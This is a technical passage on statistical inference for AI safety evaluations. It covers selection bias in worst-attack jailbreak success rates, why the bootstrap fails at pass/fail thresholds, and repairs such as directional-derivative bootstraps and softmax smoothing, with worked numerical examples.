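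Their conditional method accounts for how the attack was selected. Given that an attack was selected, its measured rate must be above the runner-up's, so its distribution is a normal curve cut off below at the runner-up's rate. The estimate is the true rate for which the observed value would be the median of this truncated distribution. It is equally likely to be too high or too low, given which attack was selected. This doesn't contradict Hirano and Porter because the target is the selected attack's true rate, not the largest true rate.

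Suppose the worst attack succeeds on 12 of 200 prompts, or 6.0%. The correction lowers this to 5.9% if the second-worst attack is at 3.0%, but to 2.5% if the second-worst is at 5.5%. In the latter case, the 95% interval runs from below zero to about 8.7%. When the worst attack leads only narrowly, the data are weak evidence about its true rate, so conditional intervals can be extremely long, and their expected length is infinite.

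An alternative is to widen the interval enough to cover all the options at once, which Andrews and colleagues call projection. For ten attacks this means 2.80 standard errors either side instead of 1.96, or 1.3% to 10.7% in the example. They also propose a hybrid that applies the conditional correction within a slightly wider projection interval. The hybrid is never longer than this wider interval, and throughout their simulation with 50 options its median length was below that of ordinary projection. However, its coverage holds only on average over the options that might be selected, and can be poor for an option that is rarely selected.

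A developer can also split the prompts, using half to find the worst attack and half to estimate its rate. The estimate is unbiased for that attack, but each step has less data. Andrews and colleagues show that more efficient methods exist for the same split.

The same bias makes results look better when a developer selects the best of several configurations. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions. When they selected and scored the best configuration on the same questions, its score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method. That gap probably overstates the selection bias, because the reference uses softmax weights across the shortlisted configurations, including weaker ones. In a closer comparison, repeatedly selecting a winner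 on half the questions and scoring it on the other half gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than selecting and scoring on the same questions. In a separate simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that intervals based on picking a single winner had coverage of only 89.8% near ties.

If a safety limit applies to every attack, the right target is the worst attack's rate, which may be higher than the selected attack's. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives intervals that hold for all candidates at once and remain fairly tight for those close to the top.

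If the developer needs only an upper bound on the worst rate, a simpler method is to compute a one-sided 95% upper bound for each attack and report the largest. The bounds don't need to be widened for the number of attacks, because the largest can fall below the true worst rate only if the truly worst attack's own bound is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. The method is valid with or without ties. When the highest count is 12 of 200, the reported bound is about 9.6%, which is far too high to show that the model meets a 5% limit.

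### Average-case and worst-case claims

All of these methods concern a fixed list of attacks. A claim that no prompt can defeat a safeguard is much harder to support by testing.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that an evaluator can estimate a model's average loss in each of m environments (known distributions of test items) to within ε. This takes a finite number of tests and no assumptions about how the model works. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must be at least proportional to m/ε². Estimating only the worst average loss generally takes no fewer tests, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which environment is worst. If the environments overlap, the evaluator can draw items from one shared distribution and reweight the results. The number of tests then depends mainly on the degree of overlap and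 only logarithmically on m.

Wu and colleagues then consider claims about every possible input. They compare a model that never fails with one that fails only on a randomly placed block of inputs. The two models give identical results unless a test hits the block. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion, and the evaluator can run a million tests, choosing each based on earlier results. If the block contains about 275,000 inputs, the tests miss it with probability at least 75%.

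Only one in four million inputs in this example is a failing input, so the two models have almost the same average failure rate, and a random sample can show that the rate is low for both. The difference between the models matters if an attacker can search for failing inputs or already knows one.

Wu and colleagues prove this result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and for evaluators who see only the model's responses. They expect something similar for neural networks but don't prove it. Knowing the model's structure can remove the difficulty. For example, a parity function computes whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half the inputs, so an evaluator who knows that the model computes a parity function would almost certainly detect a wrong one with a few random tests.

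## Why the bootstrap fails at a threshold, and what can replace it

Instead of using these formulas, an evaluator can bootstrap the 400 outcomes, compare each resampled rate with the 5% limit and report the share of resamples that pass. With 18 successes in 400, about 73% of resamples pass, but this does not by itself mean there is a 73% chance that the model is safe.

### The share of resamples that pass

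In a large test, the resampled rate θ̂* is roughly normal around the measured rate θ̂, with standard error σ/√n. The share of resamples that pass is therefore about

Φ((τ − θ̂)/(σ/√n)).

This is the earlier formula for the pass probability q, with θ̂ in place of the true rate θ. If θ = τ, the quantity inside Φ is a standard normal variable, so applying Φ gives a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If evaluators repeatedly tested a model exactly at its limit, their shares would therefore spread evenly from 0% to 100%, no matter how many prompts each test used.

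With 400 prompts, the shares are spread a little unevenly because the number of successes is a whole number. A count of 14 gives a share of about 95%, a count of 20 gives 56%, and a count of 26 gives 13%. All three counts are unremarkable for a model whose true success rate is 5%. This model gets a share above 90% in about 15% of tests and below 10% in about 7%.

The share is best understood as a very imprecise estimate of q, the chance that a fresh test of the same size would pass. In the running example, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 2.5%, where q is more than 99%, to 6.5%, where q is 13%.

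The probability that the true rate is within the limit is a separate quantity that depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. If the evaluator initially considered all rates from 0% to 100% equally plausible, 18 successes in 400 would make this probability about 63%.

The share has one legitimate use, as an approximate significance test. In large samples, one minus the share is approximately the p-value of a one-sided test of whether the rate is at the limit, and p-values are uniformly distributed when the tested hypothesis is true. Requiring a share of at least 95% is therefore a rough version of the stricter rule described earlier, which allowed at most 12 successes. With 400 prompts, however, this version is too lenient because it allows 14 successes. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% has 14 or fewer successes about 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for 12 or fewer.

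### Resampling the excess and the worst rate

The excess f(θ) = max(θ − τ, 0) has no jump, so one might expect the bootstrap to cope with it. Suppose again that θ = τ. Write Z = √n(θ̂ − θ) for the scaled error in the actual test and Z* = √n(θ̂* − θ̂) for the scaled error added by resampling. Then:

- the true error in the measured excess is √n[f(θ̂) − f(θ)] = max(Z, 0);
- the resampled excess is √n f(θ̂*) = max(Z + Z*, 0);
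- the bootstrap's version of the error is √n[f(θ̂*) − f(θ̂)] = max(Z + Z*, 0) − max(Z, 0).

Suppose the true rate is exactly at the limit, and the metric is the amount by which the measured rate exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. In standard errors, the metric's error is max(Z, 0), where Z is the measured rate minus the limit. Resampling the data changes the measured rate by a further Z*, so the resampled error is max(Z + Z*, 0) − max(Z, 0). The bootstrap works if this error, over many resamples of one data set, has nearly the same distribution as max(Z, 0). It does if Z happens to be zero. But if the measured rate is two standard errors above the limit, the resampled errors are roughly normal and centred close to zero, and if it is two standard errors below, about 98% of them are exactly zero. A larger test doesn't fix this, because Z doesn't shrink relative to Z*, so the resampled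 distribution still depends on which data set was drawn.

For a model whose true success rate is exactly 5%, the 95th percentile of the error in the measured excess is 1.75 percentage points. Bootstrapping the sample of 18 successes in 400 trials gives an estimate of 1.25 points for that percentile.

The bootstrap also underestimates bias at a kink. A resampled rate contains two independent errors of equal size, so its spread around the true rate is √2 times that of the measured rate. The bootstrap's estimate of the bias therefore averages only √2 − 1, or 41%, of the true bias. In the earlier example of ten attacks with true rates of 4%, a bootstrap correction removes about 0.9 of the 2.1 points of bias.

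The effect on confidence intervals depends on how the evaluator builds them. The percentile interval (the middle 95% of resampled values) works well enough for the excess, because it matches the transformed interval described earlier.

For the worst of several attacks, the percentile interval can miss the true rate almost every time. In the example with ten attacks at 4%, the interval's lower end is at or below 4% only if all ten resampled rates are at or below 4% in at least 2.5% of resamples. For each attack, the share of resamples at or below its true rate is roughly uniform between 0 and 1, as before. The share in which all ten rates are at or below 4% is the product of ten such numbers, which reaches 0.025 only about 0.5% of the time. In the normal approximation, a nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true worst rate in about one test in 200.

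### When the standard bootstrap is consistent

Dümbgen (1993), in *On nondifferentiable functions and the bootstrap*, showed that in such cases the resampled distribution approaches a random limit rather than a fixed one, and that this limit depends on where the estimate fell. He was interested partly in the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which behave like tied attacks when two of them are equal.

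His result implies a condition for the bootstrap to work. Let f′ be the directional derivative of f at the true value, and let Z now stand for the large-sample limit of the scaled error. The distribution of

f′(Z + h) − f′(h)

must be the same for every possible value h of Z. For a model well above the limit, f′(h) = h, the expression reduces to Z, and the condition holds. At the limit it becomes max(Z + h, 0) − max(h, 0), which clearly depends on h.

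The condition can be awkward to check for a complicated function. Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, found a simpler one for the most common case, where Z is normal with mean zero. The standard bootstrap is then consistent if and only if f is fully differentiable at the true value. ("Consistent" means that the resampled distribution of the error approaches the correct one as n grows.) An evaluator can therefore check whether the bootstrap fails with calculus alone, by looking for kinks in f at the rates the model might plausibly have.

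One direction is easy, since a linear f′ makes Dümbgen's expression equal to f′(Z) for every h. For the other direction, suppose that his condition holds and take a small step rh, with r > 0. Because f′(rh) = r f′(h), the condition implies that for every number t

E[exp(it f′(Z + rh))] = exp(itr f′(h)) · E[exp(it f′(Z))].

The left side averages a fixed function over a bell curve shifted by rh, so it changes smoothly with r, and its slope at r = 0 is linear in h. The right side's slope there is f′(h) times a number that doesn't depend on h and is nonzero for small t ≠ 0. So f′ must be linear too, which makes f fully differentiable. Hirano and Porter's impossibility proof also works by shifting a bell curve.

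If θ̂ has a normal limit but f(θ̂) does not, the standard bootstrap fails for f(θ̂), so Fang and Santos recommend treating a non-normal limit as a simple warning sign. This check applies to the theoretical distribution of the estimate, not to a histogram of resamples. If a model is exactly at its threshold but happens to score two standard errors too high, its resampled excesses will form a nearly perfect bell curve. The bootstrap can also fail when the limit is normal. For two independent, equally precise estimates x and y, the function (x² − y²)/√(x² + y²) has a normal limit at the origin, but the bootstrap fails because the function isn't differentiable there.

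Squaring the excess removes the kink, but the bootstrap still fails at the threshold. When θ = τ, the slope of max(θ − τ, 0)² is zero, so the estimation error is of order 1/n instead of 1/√n. Chen and Fang (2019), in *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy*, show that the bootstrap gets the distribution of this error wrong whenever the second-order derivative isn't zero. If that derivative is also zero, the limiting distribution is a single point and can't be used for inference. The bootstrap therefore also fails for a sum of squared excesses over several harm categories when the model is above none of the thresholds but exactly at one or more of them.

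### Smaller resamples

One repair is to draw fewer observations in each resample. It is called the m-out-of-n bootstrap:

1. Choose a number m much smaller than n.
2. Draw m outcomes with replacement from the n observed ones and compute their success rate, θ̂*.
3. Record √m[f(θ̂*) − f(θ̂)].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and treat the results as the distribution of √n[f(θ̂) − f(θ)].

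At the kink, the recorded value is approximately

max(√(m/n) Z + Z*, 0) − max(√(m/n) Z, 0).

The smaller resamples are much noisier, so the measured rate's chance distance from the threshold now has less effect. If m grows with n but m/n tends to zero, that effect vanishes, leaving max(Z*, 0), which has the right distribution.

Subsampling is nearly the same procedure, except that the evaluator draws b of the n outcomes without replacement, so each subsample is a genuine smaller test of the same model. The evaluator can use all possible subsamples, but a random selection is more practical.

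Choosing m or b is difficult. With 400 prompts, setting m = 100 only halves the influence of the accidental distance. Setting m = 20 reduces that influence to 22% of its original size, but at a success rate of 4.5%, about 40% of the resamples then contain no successes, so the normal approximation behind the method is very poor.

The m-out-of-n bootstrap has a deeper problem when the model is near the limit but not at it. If θ = τ + h/√n, the true error in the excess behaves like max(Z + h, 0) − max(h, 0), but the bootstrap still gives max(Z*, 0), which is correct only for a model exactly at the limit. For this reason Dümbgen called the method "very nonrobust" and advised against it.

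The share of passing resamples shows the same weakness. With small resamples, the share converges to one half for a model at its threshold, which is the correct limiting pass probability. But it also converges to one half for a model one standard error above the threshold, which passes about 16% of the time, and for a model one standard error below, which passes about 84% of the time.

### Estimating the directional derivative

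Fang and Santos keep the full-size resamples and change what the evaluator does with them. The ordinary bootstrap estimates the distribution of Z well, and only its treatment of f′ goes wrong. Plugging the measured rates into the formula for f′ doesn't help, because measured rates almost never tie and almost never equal the limit exactly. Their remedy is to estimate f′ with some tolerance for near-ties. For the worst of several attacks, this works as follows:

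1. Choose a tolerance κ.
2. List every attack whose measured rate is within κ of the highest.
3. Resample all n prompts for each listed attack and compute its resampling error, θ̂* − θ̂.
4. Record the largest of these errors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and use the recorded values as the distribution of the error in the measured worst rate.

The tolerance must shrink as the sample size n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n. The list will then eventually contain exactly the attacks that truly tie. Econometricians were already using special cases of this procedure, notably Andrews and Soares's method for testing whether several averages all satisfy their limits.

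Hong and Li (2018), in *The numerical delta method*, avoid the case-by-case analysis by estimating the slope numerically:

1. Choose a step size ε.
2. Draw Z* from the estimated distribution of √n(θ̂ − θ), using either resampling or a normal distribution.
3. Compute [f(θ̂ + εZ*) − f(θ̂)]/ε.
4. Repeat, and divide the results by √n to get errors on the original scale.

The evaluator only needs to compute f, so the method is convenient for a complicated composite score. Like the tolerance κ, the step ε must shrink more slowly than 1/√n. Setting ε = 1/√n reproduces the ordinary bootstrap, and Hong and Li note that subsampling corresponds to ε = 1/√b.

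In the running example, the measured rate is 4.5% and σ is about 20.7 percentage points. With ε = n^(−1/3), or 0.136, the procedure draws rates from a normal distribution around 4.5% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, computes each one's excess over 5%, and divides by ε√n, or 2.7. The result has the same distribution as

max(1.04N − 0.18, 0) percentage points,

where N is a standard normal variable. Its 95th percentile is 1.5 points. The ordinary bootstrap subtracts 0.5 instead of 0.18 and gives 1.2 points in the same approximation, while a larger step of n^(−1/6) gives 1.6. If the evaluator assumed that the model was exactly at the limit, nothing would be subtracted and the answer would be 1.7.

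The choice of method can matter more when there are several attacks. Suppose a developer tests ten attacks on 200 separate prompts each. The strongest succeeds 17 times (8.5%), two others succeed 14 times (7.0%), and the remaining seven succeed 4 times each (2.0%). Has the developer shown that the worst true rate is above 5%? These are the one-sided 95% lower bounds from a normal approximation:

| Method | 95th percentile of the error (points) | Lower bound for the worst rate |
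|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack treated as the only one | 3.2 | 5.3% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 3.4 | 5.1% |
| Numerical derivative, ε = n^(−1/3) | 3.6 | 4.9% |
| Estimated derivative, κ = 3 points | 4.0 | 4.5% |

The first two methods would lead the developer to conclude that the model exceeds the limit, and the two repairs would not. The repairs differ by 0.4 points, and a smaller κ that excluded the two attacks at 7.0% would return the last row to 5.3%. The theory specifies only how fast κ and ε should shrink, not what they should be with 200 prompts. A developer who chose them after seeing the data could often pick values that produce the conclusion they wanted.

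### Pointwise and uniform guarantees

A method is pointwise valid if, for each fixed true rate, its error probabilities approach their stated levels as the test grows. All the repairs described so far meet this standard under mild conditions. But the number of prompts needed to get close to those levels can grow without limit as the true rate approaches a kink. Uniform validity is stronger because it requires one sample size to be enough for every rate. Local validity is between the two and covers true rates within order 1/√n of the kink.

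Fang and Santos prove a local guarantee for tests of the hypothesis f(θ) ≤ 0. For the worst attack, f would be the highest true rate minus τ, so the hypothesis is that the model is within its limit. The evaluator rejects it if √n f(θ̂) exceeds c, the 95th percentile from the repaired bootstrap. Besides some technical conditions, the proof needs θ̂ to be regular and f′ to be subadditive, meaning that

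f′(a + b) ≤ f′(a) + f′(b).

The maximum has this property, since the largest of several sums can't exceed the sum of the two largest parts. Now let the true rates move away from the kink by h/√n in a direction that keeps the model within its limit, so that f′(h) ≤ 0. In large samples, the probability of a wrong rejection is about

P(f′(Z + h) > c) ≤ P(f′(Z) + f′(h) > c) ≤ P(f′(Z) > c) = 5%.

The first step uses subadditivity, and the second uses f′(h) ≤ 0. The kink is therefore the hardest case, so a test that is correct there is at worst too cautious nearby.

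Hong and Li have a uniform version for functions that are convex (the slope never decreases as one moves in a fixed direction) and Lipschitz (the slope is bounded). Because ε is larger than 1/√n, the method measures the average slope over a step longer than the sampling error. For a convex function, the average slope over a longer step is at least as large, so the method tends to overstate upward errors. The lower confidence bound subtracts this error, so it is too low if anything.

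Because the excess and the worst rate are both convex, these methods reliably give lower bounds, which can support a finding that a model exceeds its limit. To show that a model is within its limit, a developer needs an upper bound, and the repaired bootstrap's upper bound can be badly wrong near a kink.

In the running example, the measured excess is zero, and with any of the three steps more than half of the values of [f(θ̂ + εZ*) − f(θ̂)]/ε are also zero. The usual equal-tailed 95% interval subtracts their 2.5th percentile to get its upper end, which is therefore zero. This interval rules out any excess, although the ordinary interval for the rate extends to 6.5%. For models slightly above the limit, the equal-tailed interval has a large-sample coverage of only 47.5%, no better than the ordinary delta method. An interval that extends equally far on both sides of the estimate has 95% coverage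 for the excess close to the limit, dropping to 90% somewhat further above it.

The same distinction applies to warnings about subsampling. Chen and Fang cite Andrews and Guggenberger (2010), who warned that subsampling and the m-out-of-n bootstrap can give invalid tests at kinks because their approximations aren't uniform. The warning is right in general, so these methods can't be used to certify that the worst attack's success rate is below 5%. But subsampling is a special case of the numerical derivative, so Hong and Li's guarantee for lower bounds on convex functions should extend to it. Even then, subsampling may not be the best choice, because Chen and Fang note that other methods have outperformed both it and the m-out-of-n bootstrap in tests of several limits at once.

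Dümbgen proposed a more dependable alternative that tests many candidate sets of true rates. For each candidate, the evaluator simulates how large the error would be if those rates were correct, and discards the candidate if the observed data would be too surprising. The values of f at the remaining candidates form the confidence set. This takes much more computation than the bootstrap, and Dümbgen found cases in which the test statistic he used worked poorly.

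### Simulation evidence

Fang and Santos tried their method on a test of whether a treatment's effect increases steadily from the low end of the outcome distribution to the high end. They estimated the effect at 25 points of the distribution and measured the distance from the estimates to the nearest increasing curve, a function with kinks. For each setting, they simulated 5,000 data sets with 200 bootstrap draws each, and they compared tuning constants of 1 and 0.01.

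In the hardest case where the hypothesis was true, the treatment had no effect anywhere. A test with a nominal 5% error rate then rejected this often:

| Observations | Large constant | Small constant |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 4.7% to 4.9% |

When the effect did increase, wrong rejections were even rarer. Across all the settings with a true hypothesis, the only rejection rate above its nominal level was 10.3% for a 10% test. The tests are conservative, which reduces their power. With 200 observations, they rejected about 56% of the time for a moderate violation of the hypothesis, compared with the 62% predicted by theory. For the slightest violation, they rejected 6% to 8% of the time, compared with a predicted 12%. The simulation supports the claim that the repair controls wrong rejections, but it doesn't show how much the repair improves on the ordinary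 bootstrap, which wasn't included.

Hong and Li's simulation is closer to the problem here. They drew normal data with mean θ and estimated a function of θ with slope 1.5 above zero and −0.5 below. They tried eleven values of θ, some fixed and some approaching the kink at zero at different speeds, and four step sizes from n^(−1/6) down to n^(−1). With steps larger than 1/√n, the lower one-sided intervals had at least their nominal 95% coverage for every θ. Near the kink, coverage was below 95% for upper one-sided intervals and far below it for equal-tailed intervals. Symmetric intervals did well very close to the kink and far from it, but their coverage was too low when θ was comparable to the step size. The theory predicts this pattern.

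In another simulation, Hong and Li tested whether two means were both at least zero, using the sum of squared shortfalls. A version of Andrews and Soares's test with a step size of 1/√n rejected the true hypothesis too often when the means were slightly above zero. A test based on a numerical second derivative was much less sensitive to the step size.

### When a repair is worth using

None of these methods is necessary for one rate and one limit, because the one-sided test (at most 12 successes in 400) and the transformed interval for the excess already work close to the limit. The transformed interval still requires a reasonable interval for the rate itself, which the bootstrap doesn't provide when no attack succeeds, because the bootstrap interval then has zero width.

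The repairs are more useful for testing whether the worst of many attacks exceeds a limit, or for putting a lower bound on a composite score such as a weighted total of the excesses in ten harm categories. To put an upper bound on the worst rate, a developer can use the largest of the separate upper bounds for each attack, as described earlier. For the weighted total, a developer can safely compute a 99.5% upper bound for each of the ten rates and add up the weighted excesses at those bounds. The chance that any of the ten bounds is too low is at most 5%, so the bound on the total has at least 95% confidence, whether or not any category is near its limit. Fang and Santos note that projection methods of this kind need almost no assumptions about the function but can be quite conservative. Here, the developer may have to report a sizeable possible excess even for a model that is comfortably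 within every limit.

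## Replacing a hard threshold with a smooth one

Smoothing replaces the jump or kink in the formula with a curve that has a slope everywhere, so ordinary standard errors and the ordinary bootstrap work for the smoothed quantity in large samples. The repaired bootstraps instead keep the kinked formula and change how the evaluator estimates its error.

For a verdict, an S-shaped curve can replace the step from 1 to 0:

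v_β(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(τ − θ))).

The sharpness β sets how steeply the curve falls. With rates written as fractions (5% is 0.05) and β = 100, a model at 4% gets 0.73, a model at 5% gets 0.50 and a model at 6% gets 0.27. The measured rate of 4.5% in the running example gives 0.62, with a standard error of 0.24. A larger β brings the curve closer to the step but makes it more sensitive to sampling error. The curve equals 0.50 at τ for every β, although a model exactly at τ should pass.

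Evaluators smooth for two reasons. Some want to approximate the original estimand, such as the worst rate, and must increase β with the sample size so that the smoothing error becomes negligible relative to the sampling error. Others adopt a new estimand, such as the average severity of a model's responses, and have nothing to approximate. Inference is easier for a new estimand, but the result doesn't answer the original question.

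### Softmax and softplus

Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, compare two smooth substitutes for the largest of N rates:

softmax: Σ θᵢ exp(βθᵢ) / Σ exp(βθᵢ)

softplus: (1/β) log Σ exp(βθᵢ)

The softmax is a weighted average of the rates, with more weight on the higher ones, so it never exceeds the maximum. The softplus, also known as log-sum-exp, is never below the maximum. When all N rates tie, the softmax equals the maximum, but the softplus is too high by log(N)/β.

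The table applies both formulas to the true rates of ten attacks, with β = 100. It involves no sampling error.

| True rates | Worst rate | Softmax | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attacks at 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| One at 4%, nine at 3% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| One at 4%, nine at 1% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

The softmax has its largest error close to a tie, not at one. For two attacks separated by a gap Δ, it falls short of the maximum by

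Δ/(1 + exp(βΔ)).

The shortfall is zero when Δ = 0 and negligible when Δ is much larger than 1/β. It peaks at 0.278/β, when Δ is about 1.28/β. Park (2024), in *Debiased Machine Learning when Nuisance Parameters Appear in Indicator Functions*, derives the same bound for a smoothed version of max(x, 0), which also covers the excess over a limit. With ten attacks, the shortfall can reach 1.1/β, or 1.1 percentage points in the table's setting.

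### A theorem for averages of many maxima

Whitehouse and colleagues use the softmax for a problem in medicine. Patients differ in their characteristics X, doctors can choose among N treatments, and Q(k, X) is the expected outcome of treatment k for a patient like X. If every patient got the best treatment for them, the average outcome would be

V* = E[maxₖ Q(k, X)].

The corresponding quantity for jailbreaks is the success rate of an attacker who picks the most effective of N attack methods for each harmful request. It is at least as high as the worst rate discussed earlier, which assumes the attacker uses one method for all requests. The formula has a kink wherever two methods tie for best on a request, for example because neither ever works.

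The estimator has four steps:

1. Use part of the data to train a model that predicts each method's success probability from the features of the request.
2. For each remaining request, take the softmax of the N predictions.
3. Add a correction based on how far the observed results differ from the predictions, so that small prediction errors largely cancel.
4. Average the results and compute a standard error as for any other mean.

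The theorem requires a limit on the share of requests where a method's success probability is close, but not equal, to the best method's. For each method, let Δ be the gap between these two probabilities on a request. For small t > 0, the probability density of Δ at t must be at most C·t^(δ−1), for some constants C and δ > 0. Any share of requests may have exact ties. If δ = 1, the density near zero is at most C, so at most about one request in a hundred has a nonzero gap smaller than 0.01/C.

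This condition makes the smoothing error shrink faster than 1/β. Only gaps of around 1/β matter, each such request contributes an error of around 1/β, and the share of such requests is around 1/β^δ. The total is of order 1/β^(1+δ). To become negligible beside a sampling error of order 1/√n, it requires β to grow faster than

n^(1/(2(1+δ))),

which is n^(1/4) when δ = 1.

The sharpness β can't grow too fast either, because a sharper softmax magnifies errors in the predictions. Whitehouse and colleagues require the typical prediction error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4)β^(−1/2). Predictions rarely improve faster than 1/√n, so in practice β must grow more slowly than √n. When δ = 1, the prediction error has to shrink faster than n^(−3/8), which is stricter than the usual n^(−1/4) requirement for methods of this type.

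Under these conditions and some standard ones, √n times the estimator's error converges in distribution to a normal with mean zero, and the ordinary 95% interval covers the true value about 95% of the time in large samples. The softplus would not have these properties when ties are common. Its error at a tie is log(N)/β, which is larger than the sampling error if β grows more slowly than √n.

The theorem also covers other averages of maxima, such as the average absolute difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, a common measure of calibration. The absolute value of x is the larger of x and −x, so it has a kink at zero, where the predicted probability equals the observed frequency.

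### Coverage in simulations

Whitehouse and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials of one treatment against a control, with 5,000 people in each trial. In the main design the treatment had exactly zero effect on 20% of people, and the density of small nonzero effects followed the theorem's condition with δ = 0.75, 1 or 1.25. They set

β = 1.5 · n^(1/(2(1+δ))) · log log n,

which is about 27 for δ = 1, and repeated each trial 250 times. They also tried values of δ that were wrong by 0.1 in either direction.

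Across these settings, the nominal 95% intervals had coverage of 91.6% to 93.2%. In a second design, with no ties and a simpler model of the treatment effect, coverage was 94.4%. With 250 repetitions, a measured coverage of 93.2% is compatible with true coverage from 89.4% to 95.7%, so most of the results aren't evidence of a real shortfall. At δ = 1.25, however, two of the three results were significantly below 95%.

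Coverage fell further when the assumed δ was much too high, which makes β too small. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore advise choosing a larger β when in doubt. All the designs satisfied the theorem's condition, so none tested what happens when many people have small, similar, nonzero effects.

### Two attacks with nearly equal rates

A case with two attacks shows that this theorem is compatible with Hirano and Porter's, although the two seem to conflict. Under Hirano and Porter's theorem, no estimator is locally unbiased at a kink.

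Suppose a developer tests each attack on n separate prompts. The true success rates are a and a + h/√n, with h > 0, so the worst rate is a + h/√n. The softmax of the true rates is

a + (h/√n) · 1/(1 + exp(−βh/√n)).

If β grows more slowly than √n, the exponent tends to zero and the last factor tends to one half. The softmax is then close to a + h/(2√n), the average of the two rates, which differs from the maximum by h/(2√n). The sampling error is also of order 1/√n, so this bias does not become negligible relative to it as n grows.

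If both measured rates have standard error σ/√n, the average has standard error σ/√(2n). The usual 95% interval around it has these coverage rates for the true worst rate in large samples:

| Gap between the attacks, in standard errors of one rate | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 4 | 19% |

Coverage is even lower for a gap of 1.28/β, and it tends to zero as n grows because the shortfall of 0.278/β exceeds the sampling error by an increasing factor.

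This doesn't contradict the softmax theorem, which assumes the true rates stay fixed as n grows. Two attacks with equal true rates satisfy its condition. So do two attacks whose rates differ by any fixed amount, because 1/β eventually becomes much smaller than that difference. The guarantee is therefore only pointwise, and a normal distribution at an exact tie doesn't imply uniform validity.

The next table shows the trade-off for a realistic sample size. It gives the average reported worst rate for two attacks with 400 prompts each, using a normal approximation. The formula from the simulations gives β = 12 for n = 400 and δ = 1.

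| True rates | True worst rate | Plain maximum | Softmax, β = 100 | Softmax, β = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 4% and 6% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 5.2% |

The flatter softmax almost removes the upward bias at a tie, but it makes a model whose worst rate is 6% look nearly compliant with a 5% limit. The sharper softmax is reasonably accurate in the second row but keeps about two thirds of the upward bias in the first. A β of 12 is unsuitable here partly because the simulated outcomes varied on a much larger scale than rates of a few percent. A developer would have to choose β to suit the scale of the rates, but the theorem specifies only how fast β should grow.

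The softmax is better suited to the attacker who chooses a method for each request, because the averaging over requests already does some smoothing. Park gives an example in which a treatment effect x varies across people with a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation ω. The average of max(x, 0) is then

μΦ(μ/ω) + ωφ(μ/ω),

which is a smooth function of μ and ω even though max(x, 0) has a kink. A few requests with near-ties do little harm to such an average. A fixed list of ten attacks, each with one overall rate, offers no such protection.

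### Allowing for the smoothing error

Park drops the condition on small gaps and instead widens the interval to allow for two sources of bias. Smoothing lowers the target by at most 0.278/β, and the prediction errors contribute at most ½β times their mean square. Park chooses the β that makes these two bounds equal.

Park's approach gives a wider interval, whose length shrinks at the same rate as the prediction error, more slowly than 1/√n. Whitehouse and colleagues consider this slower convergence a drawback, while Park attributes it to the weaker assumptions. The approach is also hard to tune in practice, because the best β depends on the size of the prediction error, which the evaluator doesn't know. Park's coverage guarantee assumes that this size is known, and holds only pointwise.

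The same idea is simpler for a fixed list of attacks because it involves no predictions. A developer can fix β in advance, compute an upper confidence bound for the softmax, and add the largest amount by which the softmax can fall below the worst rate. In large samples, the result is a valid upper bound on the worst rate even if attacks tie. However, with ten attacks and β = 100, this adds 1.1 percentage points, which is substantial next to a 5% limit. The largest of the separate upper bounds, described earlier, doesn't require choosing β.

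### Smooth bounds for a trained classifier

A threshold can also cause problems when a developer trains a classifier, for instance to flag harmful responses. A simple classifier computes a score for each response and flags the response if the score is above zero. Suppose the developer has only 30 labelled examples and needs all of them for training. A slightly different training set would move the classifier's boundary, which could change whether responses close to it are flagged. The classifier's true error rate is therefore a non-smooth function of its fitted coefficients.

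*Small Sample Inference for Generalization Error in Classification Using the CUD Bound* (Laber and Murphy 2012, originally from 2008) keeps this error rate as the estimand and bootstraps a smooth upper bound on how far the training error could be from it. The bound is the largest difference between training error and true error among classifiers that fit the data about as well as the best one. Classifiers that fit well enough count fully, and the weight of the others declines gradually to zero as their fit worsens. An abrupt cut-off would bring back the instability of the ordinary bootstrap, while a very slow decline would admit poor classifiers and make the interval too wide to be useful.

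They tried the method on eight real and four simulated data sets, training linear classifiers on 30 or 50 examples and repeating each test 1,000 times. The table gives the range of coverage of nominal 95% intervals across the twelve data sets.

| Training examples | Smooth bound | Ordinary percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96.1% to 100% | 40.6% to 96.4% |
| 50 | 97.2% to 100% | 7.2% to 96.0% |

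The bootstrap's worst result, for a heart disease data set, dropped from 40.6% to 7.2% as the training set grew. The smooth bound's intervals were reliable but very wide. With 30 examples, they spanned 43 to 62 percentage points, which would be too wide to show whether an error rate is below 5%. Laber and Murphy had no proof of coverage at this stage.

*Adaptive Confidence Intervals for the Test Error in Classification* later supplied theory for a two-sided version that uses smooth upper and lower bounds on the error rate. Wei and Nobel (2011) explain the method in *Discussion of "Adaptive Confidence Intervals for the Test Error in Classification"*. A statistical test first picks out the examples that may lie on the boundary. The method then finds the highest and lowest error rates that any linear classifier could have on those examples, keeps the classification of the rest fixed, and bootstraps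 both extremes. If no examples are near the boundary, the interval equals the ordinary bootstrap interval. If some examples fall exactly on the best classifier's boundary, large-sample coverage is at least the nominal level.

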